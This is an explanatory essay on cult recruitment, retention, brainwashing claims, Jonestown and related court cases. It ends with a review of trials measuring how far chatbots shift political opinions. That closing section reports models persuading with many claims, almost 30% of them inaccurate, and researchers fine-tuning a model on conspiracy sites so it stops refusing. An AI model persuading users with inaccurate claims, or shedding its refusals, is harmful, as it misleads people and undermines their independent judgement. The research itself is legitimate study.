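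The rules also banned smoking, but he slipped out of the dormitory at night to smoke and met others who were doing the same. Five of them began meeting secretly to compare their doubts, and two days later they openly refused to cooperate. At the end of the week, members promised to call him a taxi but didn't, and his backpack went missing until he threatened to sue.

One of the five had a psychotic episode on the sixth evening. About a dozen members persuaded him to stay for the 21-day workshop, but the Church expelled him the same night when he got worse, and he later spent part of the summer in a psychiatric hospital. We can't tell whether the workshop caused this. But a joining rate would count him only as someone who did not join, so a low rate doesn't show that a workshop was harmless.

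Neither of these observers was a typical guest, since both had come to study the Church. The student later made a career of counselling former members and wrote about Barrytown fourteen years after his visit. Their accounts show that a workshop could affect a well-informed and hostile visitor within a few days, but finding out how often guests became members required counting them.

### Barker's study in London

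Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, first met members of the Church at a conference it held for scientists. One of them later complained to her that another sociologist was about to give a paper based on press reports and one unhappy ex-member's account. He then asked whether she would study the Church herself if it gave her access.

Barker and the Church took about two years to agree on terms. Barker (2011) recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that she insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The Church worried that the list might reach deprogrammers, whom parents paid to kidnap members and hold them until they renounced the group. They settled on a list that gave each member's dates of birth and joining but not their full name.

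Barker's interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also used questionnaires. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists samples of 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one. For comparison, Barker questioned people of similar age and background who had no connection with the Church.

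Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join the church, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. She published the results in 1984 in *The Making of a Moonie*.

Other writers have reported her figures slightly differently. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of the book, Sexton (1984) says that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Other summaries say that 90% had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and under 4% were still members in 1981. These figures are consistent if about 2% of the guests had some further involvement but didn't last a week as members, and Sexton counted them among those who did. The difference matters little to any argument about the workshops. On either version, the Church kept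 between 40% and 50% of its recruits for two years.

The count starts with people who came to a workshop, so it leaves out everyone who had already said no. Judging by the 1,621 applications, perhaps a third of the people who signed up never attended, but this is a rough guess because the applications cover 1978 as well as 1979. Neither figure includes the far larger number who walked past a recruiter in the street.

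### Galanter's 104 guests

Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, published a similar study in 1980. Of 104 guests who began the workshop sequence, 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Barker calls the two sets of results remarkably similar.

| | Barker, London area, 1979 | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Came to a first workshop | over 1,000 | 104 |
| Stayed on after two days | – | 29% (about 30 people) |
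| Joined | 8% or 10% | 9% (about 9 people) |
| Still members two years later | about 4% | – |

Galanter's joining rate is based on only nine recruits out of 104, so chance could have affected it considerably. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 16%. Barker's larger sample gives a narrower interval. If 10% of a thousand guests joined, the interval runs from about 8% to 12%, and for the 4% who were still members two years later it runs from about 3% to 5%.

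These intervals assume that each guest decided independently. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because guests at the same workshop heard the same lecturer and influenced one another, as the smokers at Barrytown did. Even so, two researchers working in different countries got nearly the same answer. Both depended on the Church's cooperation, but the Church had no obvious reason to understate its success at recruiting.

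Most of Galanter's guests who stayed beyond the weekend still didn't join. About 30 stayed, and nine of them (30%) joined, though with so few people the confidence interval is wide, from about 17% to 48%. This bears on the objection that guests who left on Sunday never received the full treatment, which someone who believes in irresistible techniques could raise against both studies. A defender of brainwashing could say the same about the prisoners on the Yalu.

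The 30% figure also overstates how persuasive the longer workshops were, because the guests who stayed on were the ones who had liked the weekend. The Chinese prisons kept everyone, including people who hated being there. Doubters left the workshops early, so the remaining guests heard less disagreement and found the group more persuasive. But this also meant the workshops had no chance to wear the doubters down, and some of the 90% might have joined if they had been unable to leave for a month.

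### Who joined

Barker found that the recruits were more often idealistic young middle-class people looking for a religious way to improve the world than the weak or highly suggestible people many had assumed them to be. Her questionnaires asked what ideals people had held when they met the Church. According to Sexton, the answer that best separated members from everyone else was that they had held "Something" as an ideal but did not know what it was. Many had also gone through a period of low confidence and unhappiness later than most people do.

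Galanter and colleagues (1979) provide more direct evidence on distress in *The "Moonies"*. They gave a 216-item questionnaire to 237 members, who scored below people of the same age and sex on a general well-being scale and reported having been considerably more distressed before they joined. Members had been taught to see joining as a rescue, so they may have exaggerated their earlier distress. Critics also complained that the Church had handled the questionnaires, which would have made it risky for members to admit being unhappy in the group.

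The workshop guests who joined had weaker ties to people outside the Church than those who stayed past the weekend and then dropped out. This agrees with what Schein saw in released prisoners, whose friends at home seemed to determine which of their beliefs lasted. Guests with a close family or a group of friends to return to could check the lectures' claims with them.

Many members had also been looking at other groups before they encountered the Church. The writer Marcia Rudin describes people "shopping around" among groups, and cites Galanter's finding that 90% of the Church's members had previously been involved in something similar. Barker's comparison with outsiders also indicates that the recruits were not a random sample of young people, even before they heard any lectures.

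### Whether 4% is a lot

Barker tested the claim, then common in the press, that the Church's methods were irresistible and irreversible. She reasoned that if the workshop alone determined who joined, everyone who attended would become a member. She counted how many did and found that not everyone joined. She concluded that mind control could hardly explain adequately why people belonged to the Church (Barker 1986, in *Religious Movements*).

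Critics of the Church replied that no serious person had ever claimed the methods worked on everybody, and that a method can be effective without doing so. They also thought Barker's figures were alarmingly high, since a weekend workshop had led almost 4% of guests to devote their lives to a Korean evangelist for at least two years. They estimated that only about 1% of the crowd at a Billy Graham revival meeting came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and those people then went home to their families and jobs.

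The comparison is fair about the size of the commitment, but the two audiences were very different. Many people in a revival crowd were already committed Christians with no reason to come forward, while everyone at a Unification workshop had agreed to give up a weekend to hear about something new. The amount of persuasion also differed. A revival meeting lasted an evening, but a recruit might have spent a month at workshops before joining and then lived among members for two years, so it is misleading to attribute the result to a weekend.

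Defenders of the new religions stressed that the guests had selected themselves and that most recruits soon left. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, adds that the Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members and was down to 2,000 or 3,000 when he wrote. He argues that a powerful technique would have produced a much larger group.

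The Church's small size is good evidence that it was no danger to the general public, but it isn't much evidence of how the workshops affected the guests. A group's size depends on how many people come to its workshops as well as on what share of them join. A method that recruited half of its guests would still produce a small group if only a few hundred people a year agreed to attend.

The high turnover is strong evidence against irreversible change, as Barker says. But recruits who left after a year may still have believed sincerely while they lived among members, much as Dr. Vincent did in prison. To tell whether the Church had produced situational belief or ordinary enthusiasm that wore off, we would need to know what recruits believed in their first months and how that changed.

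A rate of 4% is high for such a large change in someone's life, but far too low for an irresistible method. Neither side had the evidence to determine how much of it the workshops caused.

### What random assignment would have settled

Barker's comparison group helped her find out what sort of person joined the Church. It could not show what effect the workshops had, because the people in it had never applied to attend one. If they did not join, that might be because they had not attended a workshop or because they were not interested in religion.

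A fair test of the workshops would have started with people who had already applied. If the Church had received 600 applications for 300 places and drawn lots, the people admitted and the people turned away would have been, on average, equally lonely, idealistic and curious. Researchers could have followed both groups for two years, and any large difference between them would have been due to the workshop.

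The result would depend on what the researchers counted. Hardly any of the people who lost the draw would have joined the Unification Church, since the workshops were its main way in. Suppose 4% of those who attended were full-time members after two years, compared with 0.5% of those who did not. That would show that the workshop had recruited people to this Church. It would be equally important to count everyone who had joined any group that demanded a similar commitment. If 4% of those who lost the draw had joined the Hare Krishnas or a strict monastery instead, the workshop would only have affected which group people joined. If almost none had, the workshop would have led people to a kind of commitment they would not have made through their own searching.

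A few hundred people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference between 4% and 0.5%. But to distinguish reliably between 4% and 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, more than twice as many in total as attended the London workshops that year.

Even a well-run lottery would not have shown which part of the workshop mattered. Testing that would have required some guests to hear the same lectures but be free to talk among themselves, and others to read the *Divine Principle* at home. Barker has met a few members who joined after reading the book without attending any workshop, though nobody knows how many people read it and were unmoved.

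The five smokers at Barrytown are the closest thing to an accidental test of the effect of constant company. They got away from their buddies, shared their doubts, and as far as the Columbia student knew, none of them joined. He thought the talks had saved them, but five people are too few to show this. If 30% of guests who got that far normally joined, as in Galanter's sample, the chance that none of the five would join would still be about one in six. They had also broken the rules before they met, so they were probably already less likely to join.

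A lottery among applicants also couldn't have shown how the workshops would affect passers-by, most of whom had protected themselves by not being interested.

### Boonville and hidden identity

The Church had its worst reputation in the San Francisco area, where recruits often went to the farm at Boonville. Chris Edwards spent weeks there without anyone telling him that it belonged to the Unification Church. The members called themselves the Family. In *A Summer With the Moonies*, Case (1988) recalls staying on after a seminar to see what would come of a pleasant group he took to be local, with no idea that he was joining Moon's organisation.

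Such deception seems to have been common for a time. Members from different parts of the country told Galanter that in the early 1970s, when recruitment was at its height, the Church had brought in about half of its new members through deception. He said that recruitment was generally surreptitious in the San Francisco area, which was the Church's main source of recruits.

Sexton reports a lower figure from Barker's American questionnaires, in which 18% of members admitted they had not realised which church they were joining until after they had joined. Both figures may be right. Recruiters misled some people at the first meeting but told them the truth before they joined, and those people would count towards the half but not towards the 18%. People who joined without knowing may also have left sooner, in which case a survey of current members would miss many of them.

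Both figures cover only the people who joined, not the guests who went home, so neither gives a joining rate. Boonville could have been the main source of recruits because it was unusually persuasive or because it had unusually many guests. For example, a camp that recruits 20% of 500 guests and a camp that recruits 5% of 2,000 both gain 100 members. Nobody seems to have published a count of Boonville's guests to compare with Barker's or Galanter's.

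Former members' accounts can't be used to estimate how many workshop guests went home without joining, because they come only from people who joined. The same is true of the cases that parents and therapists saw, so many of which had passed through Boonville that it shaped what many of them thought a cult was. In one large American survey of 426 former cult members, 44% came from the Unification Church, and 70% of the whole sample had been through deprogramming. Barker points out that people who have been deprogrammed condemn their former groups much more harshly than those who left by themselves. Deprogrammers usually taught them that the group had brainwashed them. Former members may well be right about what happened at the farm, and their accounts agree on the deception.

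Hiding the name might not raise the joining rate. It would certainly bring in people who would have refused an invitation from Moon. Some of them would make friends before they found out and then find it hard to leave, which is presumably what the recruiters hoped. Others would be angry when they learned the truth. A camp that attracted less interested guests might also recruit a smaller share of them, even if it gained more members overall.

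The anthropologist went to Camp K after the local members had begun to identify themselves openly as part of the Church. They told her who they were at the door, and she had to sign a form naming the Church before she could go to the camp. She had expected deception, and their honesty lowered her guard.

The deception matters more to whether the guests chose freely. Barker thought the recruits were closer to making a rational choice than to being victims of an irresistible technique. By Barker's definition, a person chooses when he can foresee his options and uses his memory, values and imagination of possible futures to decide between them. A guest in London in 1979 could do that to a reasonable extent, despite the constant company and flattery, but a guest at Boonville who did not know that the Family expected him to follow Moon could not imagine the future he was being offered. He might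 still leave when he found out, but that would mean leaving the friends he had made there.

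## Who leaves new religions and who stays

More than half of the people who joined the Unification Church after the London workshops had left within two years. Other new religious movements seem to have lost recruits about as fast. These losses are little evidence about the members who stayed for ten or twenty years. The most careful defence of the idea of brainwashing is about those members, and it includes the concession that most people who meet a cult walk away.

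### How quickly people leave

Unhappy former members are the easiest to find, because therapists and parents' groups know them. In *Participation rates in new religious and para religious movements*, Bird and Reimer (1978) surveyed the general population of the Montreal area, so their sample could also include people who had drifted out of a group and never complained to anyone. After later adding a second survey, they found that about three quarters of the people who had ever taken part in one of these movements had stopped.

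A broad count of new religions includes para-religious movements, which sell things like meditation and self-improvement courses to people who mostly live at home. Someone who gives up meditating leaves little behind. Such light involvement was fairly common. Chagnon, in *Religion and Identity*, cites a poll in which 5.4% of Quebec's population were taking part, or had taken part, in a movement inspired by Eastern religion.

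Saul Levine, a Canadian psychoanalyst, studied people aged 16 to 26 who had made a much heavier commitment. They had suddenly left apparently normal, affluent families to join groups such as the Hare Krishnas, the Children of God, an Orthodox Jewish seminary in Jerusalem and a revolutionary cell in Italy. About 90% came back, according to the Kirkus review of his 1984 book *Radical Departures*, and Levine put most of these returns within two years. He thought joining was a way to practise separating from one's parents. The book's nine case histories are too few to establish a 90% rate, but he had interviewed many more joiners.

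Totals for whole movements also suggest heavy losses. More than 57,000 young people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, in its first 25 years or so, after which it had about 3,000 adult members. Barker thought that 30,000 or more people might have passed through the Unification Church in the West during the 1970s, at least three times its largest full-time membership there. These totals don't give a retention rate over any fixed period, because they mix people who joined last month with people who joined twenty years ago.

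The British sociologist James Beckford estimated that about 75% of the Unification Church's British recruits left within a year. Barker's London count implies slower losses, since 40–50% of the recruits in it stayed at least two years. The two probably defined joining differently. Counting everyone who moves in for a few days as a recruit adds many people who soon leave.

### What the leavers said

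Stuart Wright, an American sociologist, compared 45 members of the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God with 45 people who had left voluntarily. He gave each person a questionnaire and interviewed them for an hour or two. The leavers mostly described one of four experiences: their isolation from the outside world had broken down, they had become close to one other person against the group's rules, they saw that the group was not transforming the world as it had promised, or they saw that its leaders did not live by its ideals.

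Two people who trust each other can compare their doubts. The pairs of prisoners who whispered in the Shanghai jail did this, and so did the smokers at Barrytown. Wright's research on people who left suggests that a close friendship could threaten a group's hold even on people who had belonged for some time.

Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, who complained of exhaustion, poor food, endless fund-raising, harsh leaders and constant guilt. Most had suppressed their doubts for a long time and then left on impulse, after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. They had not usually left because their beliefs had changed. After leaving, some slept more than twelve hours a night for several nights, and confusion, shame and listlessness often lasted six months or longer.

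When Wright asked the former members in his study how they felt about having belonged, 67% chose "wiser for the experience", 9% (four people) chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7% chose "angry".

Dole (1991), in *Book Review*, objected that Wright had found his leavers through advertisements on college campuses and then through their acquaintances, and had relied on the groups to supply the members. He also pointed out that it was no surprise these leavers didn't talk about mind control, since they had never met the counsellors who taught other former members to do so. Some of them had described strong pressure in their own words. One had learned in the church that anyone who left would lose their salvation.

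These are fair criticisms of the sample. But Dole then defined brainwashing as any "process of manipulation, social influence, or control", which is broad enough to include most advertising.

The word a former member uses seems to depend a good deal on whom they talked to after leaving, but the angry accounts can still be true. The sociologist Bryan Wilson advised courts and researchers to avoid hostile former members altogether. Kent and Swanson (2017) checked his advice against two important court cases and found that most of what the former members said was credible and that current members often lied. Two cases are too few to show how reliable former members are in general, but they are enough to show that Wilson's rule was too strict.

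Hostile leavers are also a minority. *Are Second Generation Apostates from the Unification Church Reliable*, published in Bitter Winter, an online magazine that defends new religions, cites a survey of 120 former members of the esoteric group New Acropolis. About 72% had left without much fuss, and about 12% had turned against the group.

### How many needed help

Langone (2005), a psychologist who worked with critics of cults, compares Conway and colleagues' large American survey of former cult members with his own later survey.

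| | Conway and colleagues, 1986 | Langone's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Former members | 426 | about 300 |
| Groups they came from | 48 | 101 |
| Went through deprogramming | about 70% | 13% |
| Left with no outside intervention | – | 60% |
| Expelled by the group | – | 9% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average time in the group | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |

Both surveys passed questionnaires along chains of contacts, so neither gives the share of all leavers who needed help. Conway and colleagues found their respondents largely through parents' organisations, and parents who had hired a deprogrammer were likely to belong to one. Langone's respondents had mostly left on their own, but they had stayed unusually long. Parr and Wilson's *Leaving the Cooneyites* cites research by Wright that puts average membership at only two years. People who leave within a few weeks probably never answer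 questionnaires about cults.

Deprogrammers claimed to succeed about 65% of the time. Their critics replied that a larger share of members would have left anyway. That may be true, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a deprogrammer worked on someone for a few days, while ordinary departures took a year or more. Parents may also have hired deprogrammers mainly for children who showed no sign of coming home. To measure the effect of deprogramming, we would need to know how many similar members left in the same few weeks without it.

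### Zablocki's argument about the members who stay

Benjamin Zablocki, an American sociologist, agreed that cults recruit badly. In two articles in the journal *Nova Religio* in 1997 and 1998, he argued that brainwashing explains why some committed members find it so hard to leave, and that his colleagues were wrong to look for it in recruitment.

Zablocki reasoned that a group's leaders need members who will keep working and obeying when nobody is watching, because surveillance takes a lot of time and effort. An intense programme of confession and criticism does too, so a group would run one only if it saved more effort on surveillance than the programme required. The group would therefore do better to concentrate on members who had already committed themselves than to spend months on every curious visitor, most of whom leave after the weekend.

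If the programme works, it produces a member whom the group can send out alone and still rely on. It also raises the member's exit costs, meaning everything the member would lose or fear by leaving. Zablocki focused mainly on psychological costs, such as dread of damnation or the feeling of having no self to go back to. He compared such members to abused wives, who may be terrified of leaving and sometimes leave anyway. For this reason he denied that his theory implied any loss of free will.

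An invented example shows why low joining rates don't refute him. Suppose 1,000 people attend a group's workshops, 100 join, and 60 of those leave within two years. The group puts 20 of the remaining 40 through its programme. Ten years later, 18 of those 20 are still members, compared with 8 of the other 20. The group recruited only 10% of its guests and lost most of its recruits, yet the programme seems to have more than doubled long-term retention among the people who received it.

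It may not have done so, of course. The group may simply have picked its 20 keenest members.

Zablocki admitted that he couldn't prove his theory empirically, according to a magazine article that Gwern's *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* quotes. David Bromley, a sociologist who had studied the Unification Church, replied in the same journal that the concept was vague and untestable. He also cited the groups' poor recruitment and high turnover, but this is a weak objection because Zablocki's theory is about the few who stay. His better argument was that the groups had very different origins and leaders, so it would be strange if they had all discovered the same psychological technique at almost the same time. Zablocki could answer that confession, isolation and group criticism are old practices, and that any leader who wants loyal followers might find them by trial and error.

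### Ordinary reasons for staying

Richardson argues that the standard social psychology of conformity and attitude change explains both joining and staying. He sees recruits as active people who bargain with a group over what they will do for it, and who sometimes change the group. He adds, following Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, that the group influence we condemn in cults is very hard to distinguish from the kind we accept everywhere else. He also cites many findings that members were less distressed than before they joined, or had stopped taking illegal drugs, which could be enough to explain why they stay.

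People may also stay because they would lose almost everything by leaving. In *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self* (1986), Ofshe and the clinical psychologist Margaret Singer describe recruits who move into the group's housing, take a job in its business, hand over their savings and gradually lose touch with everyone else they know. If the group then rejects them, they lose all of it at once. Ofshe and Singer regard this as part of a programme of coercive influence. But a person could stay for these reasons without having changed their mind, as people stay in bad jobs and bad marriages.

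People can lose a great deal by leaving a religious group even if nobody recruited them. Parr and Wilson studied seven former members of the Cooneyites, a strict Christian sect with perhaps 4,000 members in New Zealand. All seven had grown up in the sect, and they left after twenty, thirty or even forty years. Leaving meant giving up family, friends and, according to what they had been taught, salvation. Six had found out that the sect began in Ireland around 1897, although its preachers traced it back to Christ's disciples. None could find anyone inside who would discuss their doubts, and one hardly dared to raise them with a sister.

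Parr and Wilson also mention the Shakers, a celibate American sect that took in orphans. The sect controlled these children's surroundings for years, far longer than any workshop or prison in this history. Yet the longer a child had lived there, the more likely they were to leave, and those who remained into adulthood did not stay as long as people who had joined as adults. Only the adult recruits had chosen to be Shakers, and that choice seems to have mattered more than years of exposure. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that enough immersion is bound to produce a loyal member, although the Shakers may not have put the children through anything like the programme Zablocki had in mind.

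### What would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that some long-standing members will rarely leave. Anthony, a psychologist and Zablocki's most persistent critic, said that Zablocki would at least have to show that converts to totalist groups had more trouble leaving than converts to other demanding groups, but he saw no way to measure the feeling of being trapped.

Researchers could try to test whether intensive programmes keep people in a group by comparing members of several groups who had belonged for the same number of years and had equally much to lose in money, housing, friends and family. Some of the groups would run an intensive programme and others would not. If members who had been through the programme still left much less often, what they would lose by leaving could not explain the difference. The researchers would have to measure commitment before the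 programme started, since otherwise they might only be finding that groups train their most devoted people.

A more direct test would remove the ordinary obstacles to leaving. It would offer each member a flat, a year's income and a meeting with their old friends, and ask them in private whether they wanted to leave. Members who said no and stayed would tell us little, because they might like the life. If most of those who said yes then left, practical circumstances had been keeping them in the group. Zablocki's theory predicts that a good number would say they wanted to leave and have the means, but still be unable to bring themselves to go.

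Nobody seems to have run either study. Singer's patients come closest to the people Zablocki describes. Many told her they had felt powerless to leave because of guilt, fear and pressure from other members, and had been hoping to be deprogrammed. But they were in therapy, and most had already been deprogrammed, so they were looking back on their membership with a new explanation of it.

*The Brainwashing Myth*, an essay by a scholar of religion, dismisses brainwashing as an untestable hypothesis. That is a reasonable complaint about the popular idea, which people apply to anyone whose beliefs they find strange. Zablocki's version is testable but has not yet passed a test.

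### Peoples Temple

The American preacher Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in the 1950s and later moved it to California. He claimed 20,000 members, but estimates of its peak membership usually range from 3,000 to 5,000. More people than that must have passed through, but nobody has a reliable figure. Around 1,000 people moved to Jonestown, the settlement the Temple built in the jungle of Guyana. That is roughly a quarter of the peak membership if it was about 4,000.

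In November 1978 the US congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and about fifteen residents asked to leave with him. Gunmen from the settlement attacked the party at a nearby airstrip and killed Ryan and four others. A few hours later Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead.

According to Barker, the killers first squirted cyanide into the babies' mouths with syringes, then poisoned the older children. The adults came last and drank from cups. The community had rehearsed this several times. Nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen, and about 200 were over 65.

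Writers still disagree about how many of the adults chose to die. Moore and McGehee (2019) call the children's deaths murder and think that perhaps 50 or 100 adults were coerced into taking the poison, but that the majority died willingly. (Rebecca Moore lost two sisters at Jonestown.) Excluding the children and the five people who died at the airstrip, there were about 600 deaths, so this estimate implies that 8% to 17% of the adults were forced. Barker is more cautious. She reports that several people were shot while trying to escape into the jungle, and she doubts that all the others were entirely willing.

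<br>

Even "willingly" needs qualifying for the adults at Jonestown. They were deep in the jungle, with armed guards nearby and no means of leaving. They had just learned that a congressman was dead and could expect soldiers to come. Before drinking the poison, many had watched their children die or had given it to them. A parent in that position might want to die without believing anything Jones had taught. Killing the children first removed what was probably the adults' strongest reason to refuse.

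The rehearsals also mattered, because someone who has lined up and drunk from a cup several times, and found each time that it was a test of loyalty, has learned to go along with it. On the last evening, some may have been unsure at first whether this was another test.

We therefore can't use Jonestown to decide between Zablocki and his critics. Devoted members acted on their leader's orders, as Zablocki would expect, but they were also isolated and subject to force, and leaving was extremely hard. The fifteen or so who asked to go with Ryan had presumably wanted to leave for some time, and they acted when an outsider offered them a way out.

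The deaths show that a group's recruitment rate is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If about 500 adults died more or less willingly, they were perhaps one in eight of the Temple's members at its height, and a tiny fraction of everyone who had heard Jones preach. Most people who encountered the Temple were in no danger from it. But high turnover can make a group more extreme. Every time a doubter left or stayed behind in California, the others had fewer people around them who might object.

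Outsiders seem not to have foreseen the danger of Peoples Temple. According to Barker, anti-cult groups did not feature it in their literature before 1978. Many of its members were poor and disadvantaged, which was unusual for a new religion, so studies of middle-class students in the Unification Church would not have helped much in predicting the danger.

### The psychologists and the courts

Many Americans concluded from Jonestown that cults controlled minds. In a Washington survey two months later, one in ten people said they had heard of a cult that the pollster had made up, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it. In 1980 the New York legislature passed a bill to legalise deprogramming, but the governor vetoed it.

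Former members were also suing the groups, and they called psychologists such as Singer to testify that they had not joined or stayed freely. Juries were likely to be receptive. Richardson cites surveys in which 78% of 383 people in Nevada said they believed in brainwashing, and 43% of 1,000 New Yorkers agreed that it took brainwashing to move someone from organised religion to a cult. Much therefore depended on whether judges would let jurors hear the experts.

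Singer led an American Psychological Association task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the board reviewing the task force's report refused to endorse it, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Scholars who defended the new religions have often cited the decision as the profession's rejection of brainwashing, which goes a bit too far.

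In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the California Supreme Court allowed two former members of the Unification Church to sue it for fraud, after lower courts had dismissed their case. They said that recruiters had denied any connection with the Church until they were already deeply involved. The court noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing existed, but thought a jury could consider the claim that the Church had deceived people into a setting where it could then influence them without their consent. The deception was essential to the ruling, and someone who had known from the start that the Church ran the workshop would have had a much weaker case.

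Anthony and Robbins complained that the court had cited Lifton and Schein as authorities for the effectiveness of brainwashing, although Schein thought the Chinese programme a relative failure given the effort put into it. A group of scholars had similarly argued in a brief to the courts that Singer relied on studies of frightened prisoners, whom the Chinese had mostly failed to convert, and then claimed that affection worked even better than force.

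Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal court in California went the other way. The defendant, charged with mail fraud, wanted to argue that the Church of Scientology's influence had made him legally insane. The judge refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify about thought reform, because scientists did not generally accept their theory as applied to religious groups that used no physical force. The ruling made such testimony much harder to use in American courts. It is evidence of what scientists accepted in 1990, but not of whether the theory is true, since a judge has no special means of testing it.

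Both sides had money at stake. Singer earned a considerable part of her income from cult cases, according to Richardson. Zablocki accused scholars of taking money from the movements they studied. Barker, Bromley and Richardson had all attended conferences that new religions paid for, and Bromley and Richardson had sometimes testified on the movements' behalf. This helps to explain why the argument was so bitter, but it doesn't show that anyone's findings were wrong.

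A court can act against a group without deciding whether brainwashing exists. In 2022 a man shot dead Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, and told police that he blamed the Unification Church for taking his mother's money. The government then asked the courts to dissolve the Church as a religious corporation, and the Tokyo District Court ordered this in March 2025. The court based its decision on the harm done by the Church's demands for donations, through which more than 1,500 people had lost about 20 billion yen in total. The Church appealed against the order, which would take away its legal status and tax privileges but leave its members free to worship.

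## Influence by text alone in trials and in long chatbot conversations

The prisons, workshops and communes all combined argument with some control over the people who heard it. Someone exposed only to text keeps control of their own body, company and surroundings, and can stop reading at any time.

Researchers can now measure the influence of text alone on a large scale. They have thousands of people talk with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask them what they believe before and after. Because they assign people to conversations at random, they can tell which changes in belief the text caused, which nobody could do for the Unification Church's workshops. But these conversations last only minutes. The evidence on conversations that last for months comes from people who chose to have them, so it is much harder to interpret.

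### A nine-minute argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for, and the statements covered 707 issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

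The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained.

Training and instructions made more difference than size. Using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.6 points to its effect, while two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Telling a model to give plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the participant added less than one point. The models did best by making many claims rather than by finding exactly the right words for each reader, which is what some people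 fear. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of those were inaccurate.

A single text did less than a conversation. The reported differences imply that participants who only read a 200-word message written by a model moved about 7 points. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 835 Americans, in which texts by the older model GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. The researchers also trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, and then trained it further on persuasive arguments. The second stage made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen reader of the more persuasive model's texts would have shifted further than a randomly chosen reader from the other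 group about 58% of the time.

### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

A shift of 9 points is easier to judge beside the effect of campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with these advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. They found that chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. A campaign video raised support by 13.5 points.

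On the minimum wage, the chatbots won over about 14 people per 100, compared with about 6 for an advertisement. The researchers took the advertisement's figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to match their sample. In the second experiment, in November 2025, newer models argued against each participant's existing view and won over between 12 and 19 people per 100, depending on the model.

The chatbots had more time to persuade people than the videos did. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot conversation contained over 600 words of argument, which take two or three minutes just to read. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards and counted anyone who moved from neutral to slight agreement as a new supporter. Unlike the workshop recruits, these supporters didn't have to commit to anything.

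Human experts were also less persuasive than AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with about 5 for ordinary people and 8 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. Coaching raised the debaters' effect to only 9.7 points. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

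Of the people who had opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who chatted with humans. These switches could be small, since moving from 45 to 55 on the scale would count. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after their chats. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

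The newest models in this trial included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No trials of models released in the second half of 2026 seem to have been published yet, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

### Signing without changing one's mind

Persuasion trials also have to distinguish compliance from belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Chatting with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

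The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The chats changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did. Because many of these signers already agreed, a signature is poor evidence of a changed mind even when nobody is under threat, though for a different reason than in the Korean camps.

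### Why an average hides the most affected readers

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and nobody else moved. The second would be far more worrying, but readers can't tell which happened if a report gives only the average.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. They sorted 84 people into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved about 4 points out of 100 on average, while the 40 in the other moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then partly drifted back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. The sorting method may exaggerate the contrast, because it divides people into groups even if they lie along a continuous range.

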